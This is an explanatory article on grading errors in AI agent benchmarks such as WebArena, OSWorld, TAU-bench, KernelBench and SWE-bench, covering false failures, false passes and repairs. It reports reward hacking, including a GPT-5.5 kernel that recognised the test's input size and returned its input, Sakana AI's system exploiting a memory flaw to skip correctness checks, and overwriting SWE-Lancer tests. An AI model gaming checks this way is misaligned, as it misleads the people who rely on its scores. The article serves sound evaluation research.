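WebArena's 812 tasks run on private copies of six websites, including an online shop, a forum and GitLab, where programmers store code. When the task is to find information, the grader compares the agent's reply with a reference answer. According to *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026), a paper on a web agent, the reply must match the reference exactly for some tasks and only has to contain it for others, and for the rest a language model judges whether the two mean the same thing. When the task is to change something on a site, a program checks the final page or the database.

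Text matching fails when a correct answer comes in an unexpected form. In one WebArena task, the agent had to find which of the top ten posts on a books forum recommended a single book. Dong and colleagues report that it correctly listed all five, but the grader recorded a failure.

Some WebArena tasks also require the agent to finish at a particular web address, a criterion listed in *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on another agent. An agent that finds the right page can fail this check by opening another page before it stops.

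Other checks look for a named element in the page's code, which the website's developers can rename or remove. One grader in OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, looked for an element of the class `search-date`. The website had dropped that class, so the grader marked correct actions as wrong. The example comes from *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post by Daniel Kang, a co-author of the benchmark checklist by Zhu and colleagues.

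Most OSWorld tasks end with a check on the final state of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the agent controls. Listing every acceptable state is difficult. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), which describes the maintainers' repairs to the benchmark, gives several examples. In one task, the agent must set double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. The empty line between them may or may not change too, depending on how the agent selects the text, and both results are correct. In another, the agent must join two tables, but the instructions don't specify what to do with the second header row. Some tasks had also been marked as impossible even though agents could complete them by installing an extension.

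A judge model can accept any wording or route, but it must infer what the agent did from the record. It can also reject successful attempts. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested their own judge, WebJudge, on WebArena runs that people had already graded. Using OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge marked only 58% of the successful attempts as successful.

### An audit of 150 recorded failures

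To measure how often recorded failures are wrong, Dong and colleagues sampled public trajectories from five benchmarks, covering a range of agents and, for OSWorld, a range of applications. They set eight aside to calibrate their labelling instructions and kept 150. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet each reviewed every trajectory with its screenshots and labelled it as a real agent failure, a good result that the grader rejected, a broken task, or a case with unclear evidence.

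The two models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of the failure on 74 trajectories. Two groups of people then labelled these and 30 of the others, 104 in all, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. When the two groups agreed, their label was final; otherwise a majority vote decided. For the remaining 46 trajectories, Dong and colleagues used the label both models had agreed on.

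Of the 150 recorded failures, 23 (15.3%, 95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%) were wrong. The agent had succeeded in 16 cases (10.7%), and the task was broken in seven (4.7%). Another five cases remained unclear.

| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Failures audited | False failures | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Reply, web address, page state | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
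| AssistantBench | Reply, after a search of the live web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| VisualWebArena | As WebArena, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Fields in business records | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate for different reasons. WebArena's errors all came from text matching that rejected correct replies, while AssistantBench's all came from broken tasks. In one, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from the search engine DuckDuckGo and then ran into a CAPTCHA, a test that keeps automated programs out, at Google. One OSWorld task asks for the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery data. Better text matching would fix the WebArena errors but not the broken tasks.

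WorkArena's grader reads specific fields in the records of ServiceNow, a business program, which probably leaves less room for valid alternatives. But the sample is too small to rank the five benchmarks. WorkArena had no grading errors in 24 failures, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. WebArena had five in 23, with a confidence interval of about 10% to 42%.

The labels are uncertain too. Among the 104 trajectories that people reviewed, which included all the disputed ones, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% in Claude's labels to 20.2% in those of one human group. The labels also depend on the available evidence. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 false failures instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10.

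Dong and colleagues sampled only recorded failures, so their audit could not find false passes. Their 15.3% does not show whether scores on these benchmarks are too low overall, because false passes could cancel some or all of the score lost when checkers reject valid answers.

### How much correct work WebArena rejects

Xue and colleagues reprint an earlier study's results, which fill this gap for WebArena. The results come from the same public collection of web-agent runs that Dong and colleagues sampled, but here people graded both the recorded passes and the recorded failures.

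| Model | Success rate according to people | Success rate according to WebArena's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

The rule-based scores are too low for every model, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o is nine points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL when people score the attempts, but four points behind under the rules. Claude's lead over Qwen shrinks from 22 points to one. The percentages imply about 78 attempts per model, so GPT-4o's nine-point lead is only seven attempts, too few to establish whether it is better than Qwen in general. But both sets of scores cover the same attempts, so luck in the runs cannot explain why the order changed.

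The published figures imply that people judged 119 of 310 attempts successful. The rules accepted 81 attempts, including only 64 of those 119, so they wrongly rejected an estimated 55. Those 55 are 24% of the 229 recorded failures, close to the 22% that Dong and colleagues found, and 46% of the successful attempts. The second percentage is higher because the agents failed most of the time, which left fewer successful attempts than recorded failures.

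The rules also accepted 17 of the 191 wrong attempts (9%). With these two error rates, WebArena's score would be too high only for an agent whose true success rate was below about 16%.

Grading errors seem to affect more recent agents less. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed every recorded failure of GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks from WebArena. They ran the model with a memory aid and a limit of 15 or 25 steps, and tried each limit with and without written guidance on how to use the sites. Across these four settings, the grader rejected 15.5% to 24.6% of correct attempts. Common causes were strict formatting rules, changes that the final check missed, and valid results followed by a last action that the grader could not handle.

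| GPT-5.5 with memory aid | Successes according to WebArena | After human review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 |
| 15 steps, with guidance | 49 | 61 |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 |
| 25 steps, with guidance | 51 | 63 |

Without the guidance, the agent originally scored six tasks lower with 25 steps than with 15. After human review, the difference is one task. One possible reason is that an agent with more steps has more chances to carry on after finishing the job, though Gan and colleagues do not test this. The review also raises the apparent benefit of the guidance from zero to three tasks at 15 steps and lowers it from eight to six at 25, but neither corrected gain is statistically significant. Gan and colleagues were grading their own additions to the agent, and they re-checked only failures, so their corrections could only raise the scores.

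### When the website changes

Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome browser section no longer worked because they use live websites whose layout, addresses or functions had changed since the checks were written. Zhu and colleagues report that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 points in that section. Thirteen tasks are 28% of 46, so a loss that large would mean UI-TARS had done every broken task correctly. On the full benchmark of 369 tasks, the same 13 are worth at most 3.5 points.

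Some changes break only the check, while others make the task impossible. One OSWorld task asked the agent to export results from speedtest.net as a table, but the site later removed the export function. The car-rental site Budget.com added a CAPTCHA. XLANG Lab warns on its *OSWorld* project page that eight Google Drive tasks may fail during setup, before the agent starts, if the machine's network address changes. An agent's score can therefore fall from one month to the next even if the agent stays the same.

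Tasks based on live websites can go out of date quickly. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a benchmark built from real websites that was then about two years old, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference steps. WebArena avoids most of this problem by hosting its own sites, but those sites depend on files that someone has to keep available. *Web$hell* (2026), a paper on a tool for web agents, reports results on only 789 of WebArena's 812 tasks because its researchers could not download the Wikipedia data that the other 23 require.

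### Wrong answers that pass

WebArena's graders are also too lenient in places. In one task, the agent had to work out how long a route takes. WebArena accepted its answer of "45 + 8 minutes", which is 53 minutes, although the right answer was 63. Kang attributes the error to the model that WebArena uses to grade some answers.

Zhu and colleagues describe two more ways to pass. Some tasks only require the reply to contain the reference answer, so an agent can add any amount of irrelevant or contradictory text and still pass. For tasks that have no possible answer, the judge accepts an empty reply, so an agent that does nothing passes. They estimate that these faults raise scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points.

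This is consistent with the evidence that WebArena's scores are too low. A rule that requires an exact phrase rejects correct answers that are worded differently and accepts wrong answers that include the phrase. For the four models above, false failures exceeded false passes by 12 points on average. An agent that lists every plausible answer in its replies would benefit from the same rules.

### What the repairs changed

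*WebArena Verified*, a repaired version from 2025, keeps the original websites. Its developers audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced the loose text matching. The agent now replies in a fixed format with separate fields for the type of work it did, the outcome and the data it found. The new grader converts common kinds of data to a standard form before comparing them, so "Jan" and "January" count as the same month.

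The new version has no judge model. It checks what an agent did on a website by reading a log of the browser's requests, so it can re-grade old runs without restarting the websites. ServiceNow's documentation, *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, describes a false pass that the new format prevents. An agent asked to retrieve data opens the right page and stops. The original grader accepted this because it checked only the page, but the new one also requires the data.

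The repairs reduced false failures by about 11% for the one baseline agent the developers evaluated. Testing one agent cannot show whether the repairs would reorder a leaderboard, but GPT-4o and Qwen switched order under human grading, which suggests that the repairs could.

WebArena Verified, the repaired grader, also misses some valid results. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tests Baya, an agent that can work through a website's programming interface instead of clicking through its pages. Baya can publish the forum post a task asks for, but WebArena Verified does not count this as a success because the browser never sent the expected request. For some tasks, the paper therefore combines the original WebArena checks with the new instructions. *Surfer 2* instead grades some WebArena tasks by a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. So two papers can report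 WebArena scores for the same 812 tasks but use different criteria for success.

A subset's name doesn't reliably identify its tasks either. The "Hard" subset of WebArena Verified has 137 tasks in the paper and 258 in ServiceNow's documentation.

OSWorld needed repairs even though its makers had spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before releasing it in April 2024. By July 2025 other laboratories had reported about 300 problems, and a team of around ten people spent two months fixing them to produce OSWorld-Verified. Where possible, the team changed the grader and left the task alone. It accepted more solutions, allowed small differences in colour and formatting, and replaced some checks on page elements with checks on web addresses. It also moved the tests to Amazon's cloud service and offered to run other developers' agents there, because some groups had been altering tasks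 on their own machines to get higher scores.

XLANG Lab then ran a range of agents on the new version. CoACT-1 came first with 60.8%, and UI-TARS scored 40.0%. These results don't show how much the repairs raised scores, because XLANG Lab does not compare them with the same agents' results under the old graders. A comparison with older published scores would not isolate the effect of the repairs either, because the machines and agent programs also changed.

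The repairs did not remove all the errors. The eight false failures and two broken tasks that Dong and colleagues found among their 57 OSWorld failures came from runs on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version. In August 2026, according to a copy of the official results in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% and the best system 90.2%, compared with about 72% for people in the original study. The best system fails only about 36 tasks, including any that nobody can complete.

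XLANG Lab has since built a successor with 108 much longer tasks. Each task has many weighted checkpoints, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page. The leaderboard gives partial scores, but Epoch AI's chart counts a task as completed only if it passes every checkpoint, so small grading errors add up. If a task had 20 checkpoints and each wrongly rejected 1% of correct work, independently of the others, about 18% of fully correct attempts would be marked as failures.

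### WebVoyager scores of nearly 90%

WebVoyager tests agents on 15 live websites, and a language model judges their screenshots and final reply. Its scores seem to have greatly overstated how well agents could use the web. Browser Use, an open-source agent, came out in late 2024 with a claimed success rate of 89%, according to a blog post by Xue and colleagues on their study. A few weeks later, OpenAI reported 87% for its agent Operator.

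Xue and colleagues then built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had at least two people grade every run. Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. Browser Use completed 30.0%, slightly less than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. Harder tasks and stricter grading both contributed to these drops, but other results in the study help separate the two effects.

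To isolate the effect of the tasks on scores, Xue and colleagues wrote a simple agent that types one query into Google and opens a result. People graded its work on 100 tasks from each benchmark, and it solved 51% of the WebVoyager tasks and 22% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks. Since the agent was the same and people graded both sets, the 29-point difference comes almost entirely from the tasks.

The search agent solved about half of the easy Online-Mind2Web tasks, which take a person five steps or fewer, similar to its result on WebVoyager. Operator completed 83.1% of the easy tasks under human grading, close to the 87% OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. Harder tasks could therefore account for most of Operator's drop from WebVoyager to Online-Mind2Web.

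For Browser Use, the grader probably matters more. Xue and colleagues applied WebVoyager's judge, running on GPT-4o, to the Online-Mind2Web runs. It agreed with people on only 71.3% of Browser Use's attempts, mainly because it reads the agent's final reply and often treats its claims as true. In one task, Browser Use had to find Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, and it confidently presented a list that included cars in Wisconsin and California.

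Even if every disagreement were a false pass, Browser Use would have scored about 59% with this judge, still 30 points below its claimed score. The judge's leniency therefore explains at most about half of the drop, unless the judge is much more lenient on WebVoyager's own tasks. The test conditions may explain some of the rest, because Xue and colleagues told the agents not to use Google Search and stopped Browser Use after 25 steps.

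Another study, *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026), stays closer to the original tasks. It cleaned up the benchmark and had people grade Operator, which scored 68.6%. This suggests that harder tasks are not the whole explanation for Operator either. But the clean-up also made the benchmark harder, because it replaced easy questions that a model might answer from memory and required the agent to use a named website. Finding the right recipe on another site, for example, now counts as a failure. Several of the researchers work for Emergence AI, which makes a competing agent. Having people re-grade the original WebVoyager runs would be a cleaner test of the grader.

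A company can afford human grading, but not for daily development. On its *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* page, Careerflow offers to grade all 300 Online-Mind2Web runs for $3,500. The automatic alternative, WebJudge, agrees with people on about 85% of runs, but its errors depend on the underlying model. With GPT-4o it overrated Operator by 10.5 points, and with o4-mini it underrated Claude Computer Use 3.7 by nine points. The OSU NLP Group therefore lists human and automatic scores separately on its *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* and asks developers not to show the judge the agent's final reply.

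## TAU-bench, KernelBench and SWE-bench: graders that accept wrong work

Developers have much more reason to investigate when their agent's correct work is marked wrong than when it passes. Outsiders found most of the known false passes on TAU-bench, KernelBench and SWE-bench by testing an agent that should have scored zero, examining published code, or adding tests.

### An airline agent that does nothing

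TAU-bench, also written τ-bench, tests customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. The agent chats with a customer played by a language model, must follow a written company policy, and uses tools to look up and change database records. When the conversation ends, the original grader checks that the database matches a reference state and that the agent's messages contain any text the task requires, such as the amount of a refund. *Tau-Bench*, a blog post on the benchmark, writes the result as a product of two factors, each 0 or 1, so an agent that makes the right booking but quotes the wrong price fails.

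Some customers ask for things they cannot have, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the reference state for these tasks is the unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues noticed that an agent can therefore pass by sending an empty reply, without looking up the booking or reading the fare rules.

These tasks make up 19 of the 50 tasks in the airline set (38%) and 6% of the retail set. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38% on the airline set, which is higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. A working agent can fail these tasks by making a change it should have refused. The GPT-4o agent must have done this at least occasionally, because passing all 19 would have given it a score of at least 38%.

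TAU-bench also measures reliability, which is the chance that an agent solves the same task in all of several tries. On the retail set, GPT-4o's score drops from about 61% for one try to about 25% for eight. The agent that does nothing behaves the same way every time, so its 38% score would not drop.

The 38% is a better baseline for airline scores than zero, but it does not measure how much the rule inflated any real agent's score. An agent that reads the policy and refuses deserves to pass, but the grader also passes an agent that got confused and gave up.

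The text rule can also be exploited, because the grader only checks whether the required text appears in the agent's messages. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, that text appears word for word in the database. An agent that changes nothing and sends the customer the entire database would score 40% on the airline set.

The second version of the benchmark, which Barres and Dong (2025) describe in *τ²-Bench*, added a telecom domain where the customer also has tools and the agent must talk the customer through using them. According to *Tau-Bench*, the telecom grader runs specific checks on the outcome instead of comparing databases. The airline and retail sets changed less. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) reports that τ²-bench still grades them on the final database and the required information, so an agent that does nothing can presumably still pass the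 tasks that call for no change.

Most of the later repairs correct wrong answers in the key. The project's description, *tau2 bench*, lists more than 75 fixes to airline, retail and banking tasks, including wrong expected actions and constraints that no agent could satisfy. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a leaderboard run by Princeton researchers, lists known faults in the grading or instructions of 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps the other 26. In some of the dropped tasks, the key required the agent to cancel a flight that the policy forbids cancelling, so the grader passed agents that broke the policy and failed agents that followed it. HAL's list does not include tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, so the clean subset may still contain some.

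Zhu and colleagues found a bigger flaw in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. The agent could overwrite the test files with a check that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

### KernelBench: GPU code tested at one size

A kernel here is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), for example to multiply two tables of numbers. In KernelBench, a model is given a reference program written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and has to write a faster kernel in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for GPUs. The grader runs both programs on random inputs, checks that the outputs agree and measures the speedup.

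These inputs had random values, but their shape, such as the number of rows and columns, and their layout in memory were the same in every test of a task. A kernel can be correct for one shape and fail for another, for instance if it splits the rows into blocks of 32 and skips any left over. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a set of published kernels and found that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points.

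Those kernels all came from one system, Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, so the 31 points may not apply to kernels from other models. The failing kernels also may not all be wrong. Engineers often write GPU code for a single fixed size because it runs faster, and such a kernel is a false pass only if the task called for code that works at other sizes. To settle this, *Kernel Contracts* (2026) sensibly proposes stating the sizes each kernel is meant to handle and having the grader test it on random sizes from that range.

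Random test inputs can also fail to expose a wrong kernel. One KernelBench task uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. All the test inputs were positive, so the correct output was identical to the input. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the test's input size and returned the input. For every other size, the kernel did the real computation, which *KernelBench-Verified* takes as evidence that the shortcut was deliberate. The kernel was measured as 374 times faster than the reference, the largest speedup in the benchmark. A test with negative numbers at the original size would have caught it, but testing more sizes would not.

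*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, describes a fault in the evaluation software. The reference program's correct output was still in memory when the generated kernel ran, and the kernel could end up using that memory for its own output, so a kernel that computed only part of the answer could pass. The Kevin team had to fix this before training, because the model would otherwise have been rewarded for unfinished work.

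### Sakana AI's hundredfold speedups

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to turn PyTorch programs into CUDA kernels. The company claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster (Hackster, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

A Twitter user soon examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, according to the newsletter Import AI (24 February 2025). In a number of cases, the flaw let a kernel avoid the correctness check. The speedups of those kernels were meaningless, since a program that skips the work finishes early.

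Sakana AI conceded the point in a statement that Hackster added above its original article. The company wrote that its system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, that it had closed many of the loopholes, and that it was revising its paper and results. It added, "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers."

Sakana AI's researchers later built a stricter test called robust-kbench. According to *Kernel Contracts*'s summary of that work, kernels that cheat can pass KernelBench's check with false speedups of 50 to 120 times, for example by returning stored outputs for particular inputs. These false speedups are as large as the biggest ones Sakana AI had announced, but they don't show that its smaller speedups were false.

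False passes are especially damaging when a developer generates many kernels for each task and keeps the fastest one that passes. If the grader accepts only 1% of wrong kernels and the system produces 100 wrong kernels for a task, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A wrong kernel that passes is often the fastest because it skips some of the work, so the developer keeps it over correct ones. A grader accurate enough to score single attempts may therefore be far too weak for this kind of search.

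Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which made KernelBench, responded to reports like these with a new version. *KernelBench v0.1* describes better tasks and more robust tests, and gives common examples of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting the grader. For instance, some models call ready-made PyTorch operations instead of writing a kernel. The output is correct, but the model has not shown the ability the task is meant to test.

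The lab also provides a guideline for judging whether a claimed speedup is plausible, which is probably the easiest safeguard to apply. A GPU can move only so much data and do only so much arithmetic per second, so anyone can calculate the minimum time a task could take. A kernel that runs faster than that must be skipping some of the work.

### UTBoost: more tests for SWE-bench

The SWE-bench tests that reject some correct patches also accept some wrong ones, because a developer who has just fixed a bug may test only the most obvious case. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks with too few tests in SWE-bench Verified and in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 fairly self-contained tasks.

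Their program gave GPT-4o the issue, the original tests and an outline of the project's files. The model chose the files, then the functions and finally the lines where new tests belonged, and wrote the tests. The program then ran them on the developer's code and on every agent patch that had passed the original tests. When a patch behaved differently from the developer's code, two of the researchers decided by hand whether the patch was wrong or the new test was unfair.

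A task from seaborn, a library for drawing statistical charts, is typical. The issue asks that a curve-fitting function handle missing data in its inputs, x and y. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, which works only if both lose the same number of values. The patch passed the original test, which has missing values in both inputs. A new test with a gap only in x caught the bug, because the two lists then have different lengths and the function stops with an error.

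Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found a fault in how SWE-bench reads test results. The evaluation software searches test logs for test names, and it misread names that ran over more than one line. In one Django task, it recorded "Regression for #9362" as a test name. More than half of the tasks in both Lite and Verified had such errors in their lists of required tests. After correcting them, the researchers found 64 wrong patches that had passed in Lite and 79 in Verified.

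| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with too few tests | 23 of 300 (7.7%) | 26 of 500 (5.2%) |
| Accepted patches for those tasks that failed the new tests | 170 of 599 (28.4%) | 92 of 584 (15.7%) |
| Wrong patches found in total, including those from misread logs | 176 | 169 |
| Leaderboard positions that changed | 18 of 44 (40.9%) | 11 of 45 (24.4%) |

The 28.4% and 15.7% apply only to patches for the under-tested tasks, so they are not the error rates of the two benchmarks. Some accounts say that a quarter of the leaderboard was wrong and others say 41%. Both figures are correct, but they describe different leaderboards as they stood on 15 December 2024 (last row). Zhu and colleagues are citing the result for Verified when they write that 24% of the top 50 positions are incorrect.

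The changes were small. On Verified, the Amazon Q agent lost seven patches and the second-placed agent, devlo, lost three, so Amazon Q's 0.8-point lead became a tie at 53.6%. On Lite, no agent moved by more than three places in the published lists. Some changes only separated agents that had been tied. Moatless Tools and Honeycomb, for example, both had 38.33% before the correction, and Honeycomb was a point ahead afterwards.

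### One accepted patch in five

UTBoost's count was a minimum, since it depended on GPT-4o writing the right tests. Its first author, Boxi Yu, then led a more aggressive project, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5 to write tests for any lines affected by the fix that the existing tests did not run. GPT-5 also wrote deliberately wrong patches that could pass the tests so far, and then wrote more tests to catch those patches.

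At the end of 2025, the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified had a total of 11,041 accepted patches. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these (19.8%), whereas UTBoost's tests rejected only 105. The average score fell by 14.6 points. The top agent, TRAE, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place. All 30 agents changed position.

Stricter tests can require things that the issue never mentions, a problem OpenAI also found in the original tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the developer's solution, and corrected those tests. They also examined 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as faulty logic and 35 as incomplete fixes.

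Even so, some of the remaining rejections are open to dispute. In the paper's main example, the task is to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The developer's code converts the password to text first, in case it is a number. The original test uses a text password, so 25 agent patches without the conversion pass it. Those patches would break on a numeric password, but a reasonable programmer could assume that a password is already text. The true share of wrong patches may therefore be somewhat lower than one in five.

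Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests, described earlier, added between 33 and 60 tasks to each leading agent's score. The stricter tests of Yu, Cao and colleagues removed 73 on average. The two projects used slightly different lists of agents, and each probably overstates the kind of error it looked for. Because the errors are similar in size and opposite in direction, it is hard to say whether a typical score on SWE-bench Verified is too high or too low.

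The same method lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, although OpenAI's reviewers put only 4% to 9% of that benchmark's tasks in their low-coverage category. Part of the difference arises because the sample includes only tasks that at least one agent had passed. The rest suggests that people who review tests tend to overlook what is missing from them. The 93 developers who screened SWE-bench Verified also missed the 26 tasks that UTBoost found.

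### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

A patch can pass every test and still be unfit for use. METR studied this in 2026 by hiring four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, to review 296 patches by AI agents for 95 tasks. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers decided whether to merge each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

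Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's merge rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

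Maintainers gave a main reason for each of these rejections, and many of the patches worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Only the patches that failed to fix the issue or broke other code are false passes, because those are the failures SWE-bench is supposed to detect. The reasons also differed between models, and GPT-5's code was notably lower in quality than the Claude models' code. A leaderboard based on merge decisions might therefore rank models differently even if SWE-bench's tests were perfect.

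METR favoured the agents by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which a real project would normally demand. But the agents were also at a disadvantage because each had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing code that maintainers would accept. It thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems and notes that newer models might do better.

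METR had the maintainers check 31 patches that had failed the tests, and found only one task out of 27 where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Aggarwal and Hu's work implies a much higher share. METR's sample is small, and maintainers may reject a patch that fixes the bug, but the result is some evidence that Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests were too lenient.

### Do these errors scramble the rankings?

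The UTBoost and SWE-ABS papers both present changes in rank as evidence that test errors distort the leaderboard. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) tested this in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* with a control that neither paper had used. They removed the passes that the SWE-ABS tests reject from the results of the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified as of September 2026. As the control, they removed the same share of passes, about a sixth, at random.

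Of the 18 neighbouring pairs with unequal scores, the correction reversed eight. Random deletion also reversed about eight, with a 95% range of four to eleven, so the correction changes the order of neighbours no more than chance would.

This is less surprising given that neighbours on the list are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, or one or two tasks out of 500. If an agent has 390 passes and a one in six chance of losing each, it will lose 65 on average, give or take about seven. The difference between two agents' losses varies by about ten, so a lead of one or two tasks will disappear or reverse a little under half the time, or about eight times in 18.

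Dong, Zhan and Hu do not conclude that the errors are harmless. The stricter tests rejected from 10.8% of one agent's passes to 23.2% of another's, and these rates differ by more than chance would explain. In 11 of the 18 pairs, the difference between the two agents' error rates was statistically significant and larger than the gap between their scores. But the original order of those pairs carried almost no information, because none of the 45 possible pairs among the top ten differed significantly in score before any correction.

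The correction did matter for larger differences. Dong, Zhan and Hu sort agents into tiers of agents whose scores are statistically indistinguishable. The top tier contained 23 of the 30 agents under the original tests, but only five under the stricter ones. The 18 agents that dropped out were still almost impossible to separate from one another, but the benchmark could now distinguish them from the best. That is useful to someone choosing an agent, and could not be learned from the official ranking.

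TRAE's fall from first place to fifth looks less dramatic because it ended 3.2 points behind the new leader, and the statistical test that Dong, Zhan and Hu use reliably detects only gaps of about 6.3 points or more. Their result also depends on the SWE-ABS tests being correct. If some of those tests are unfair, the five agents left in the top tier may be there partly because their coding habits most resemble the original developers'.

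Corrections have moved agents much further in the rankings on another kind of benchmark. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected part of BIRD, a benchmark in which agents turn questions into database queries, and ran 16 agents on the original and corrected tasks. The agents moved by five places on average, and some by as many as nine. If the new order were unrelated to the old one, they would move by an average of 5.3 places. Either the original ranking was nearly worthless, or the set of tasks was too small to rank these agents reliably. A random control like the one above would help to tell which.

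Errors can also change a clear ranking if they favour one agent strongly enough. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looked for passes that models had not earned on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It found 10 among the 78 passes it counted for GPT-5.6 Sol and none among the 68 for GPT-6 Astra. The 95% intervals for the unearned share, 7% to 22% for Sol and 0% to 5% for Astra, do not overlap. At those rates, removing the unearned passes would lower an 80% score to about 70% for Sol and leave it unchanged for Astra.

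## CORE-Bench: from 42% to 95% with the same model

In late November 2025, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. On 3 December, the benchmark's maintainers put the same model's score at 95% and declared the benchmark solved. About two thirds of the increase came from using a different scaffold, and the rest came from corrections to the grading.

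### What the agent has to do

Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built the CORE-Bench benchmark from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science. They took the papers from CodeOcean, a site where researchers share code that others can run, and kept only those whose results they could reproduce. They set 45 papers aside for testing.

At the Hard level, the agent gets a paper's code, data and README file. It has to install the right software, work out which command to run, and answer questions about the output, such as how accurate a model was or how a line in a plot is labeled. Each paper comes with one to eight questions, and the agent passes only if it answers all of them correctly, so a single grading error can make it fail the whole paper.

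### An interval with no width

Some programs give slightly different results every time, so Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times. The grader accepts a number if it lies within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain a new result 95% of the time. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, a follow-up by the maintainers, print code that calculates such an interval from the mean of the runs, their standard deviation s and the number of runs n:

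mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

For three runs t is 4.30, so the interval extends about 4.97 standard deviations either way.

Suppose the three runs give accuracies of 0.912, 0.912 and 0.913. Then s is about 0.0006, the interval runs from about 0.909 to 0.915, and an agent that reports 0.9121 passes. But if all three runs give 0.912, s is zero and the interval shrinks to the single number 0.912. An agent that reports 0.9121 now fails, even if the program printed 0.9121 and the reference answer came from a figure that rounds it. An agent also fails if a newer software library gives it 0.9120000000000001.

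Only 17 of CORE-Bench's 181 questions have answers that vary between runs. Many of the other answers are words, however, so the interval does not apply to them.

### From 19 tasks to 42

The first score came from the HAL leaderboard, which the same Princeton group runs. The group had tested Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, HAL's standard scaffold for this benchmark. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, then told the maintainers that the model did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and pointed out several grading errors. The maintainers spent three days checking his results and published their conclusions in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

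| Opus 4.5 | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
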